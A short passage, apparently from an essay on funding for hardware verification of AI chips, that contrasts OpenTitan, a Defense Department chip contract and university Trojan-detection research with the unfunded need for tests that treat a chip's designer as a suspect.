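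Other organisations fund relevant work for their own reasons. Google and its partners develop OpenTitan because they need secure computers. The US Defense Department's $3.1 billion contract with GlobalFoundries is worth more than 200 times the two rounds of philanthropic funding combined, but it is for buying chips the American government can trust. University groups continue to study chip inspection and Trojan detection. A verifier can use much of what they learn, but somebody would still have to pay for tests that treat an AI chip's designer as a suspect.
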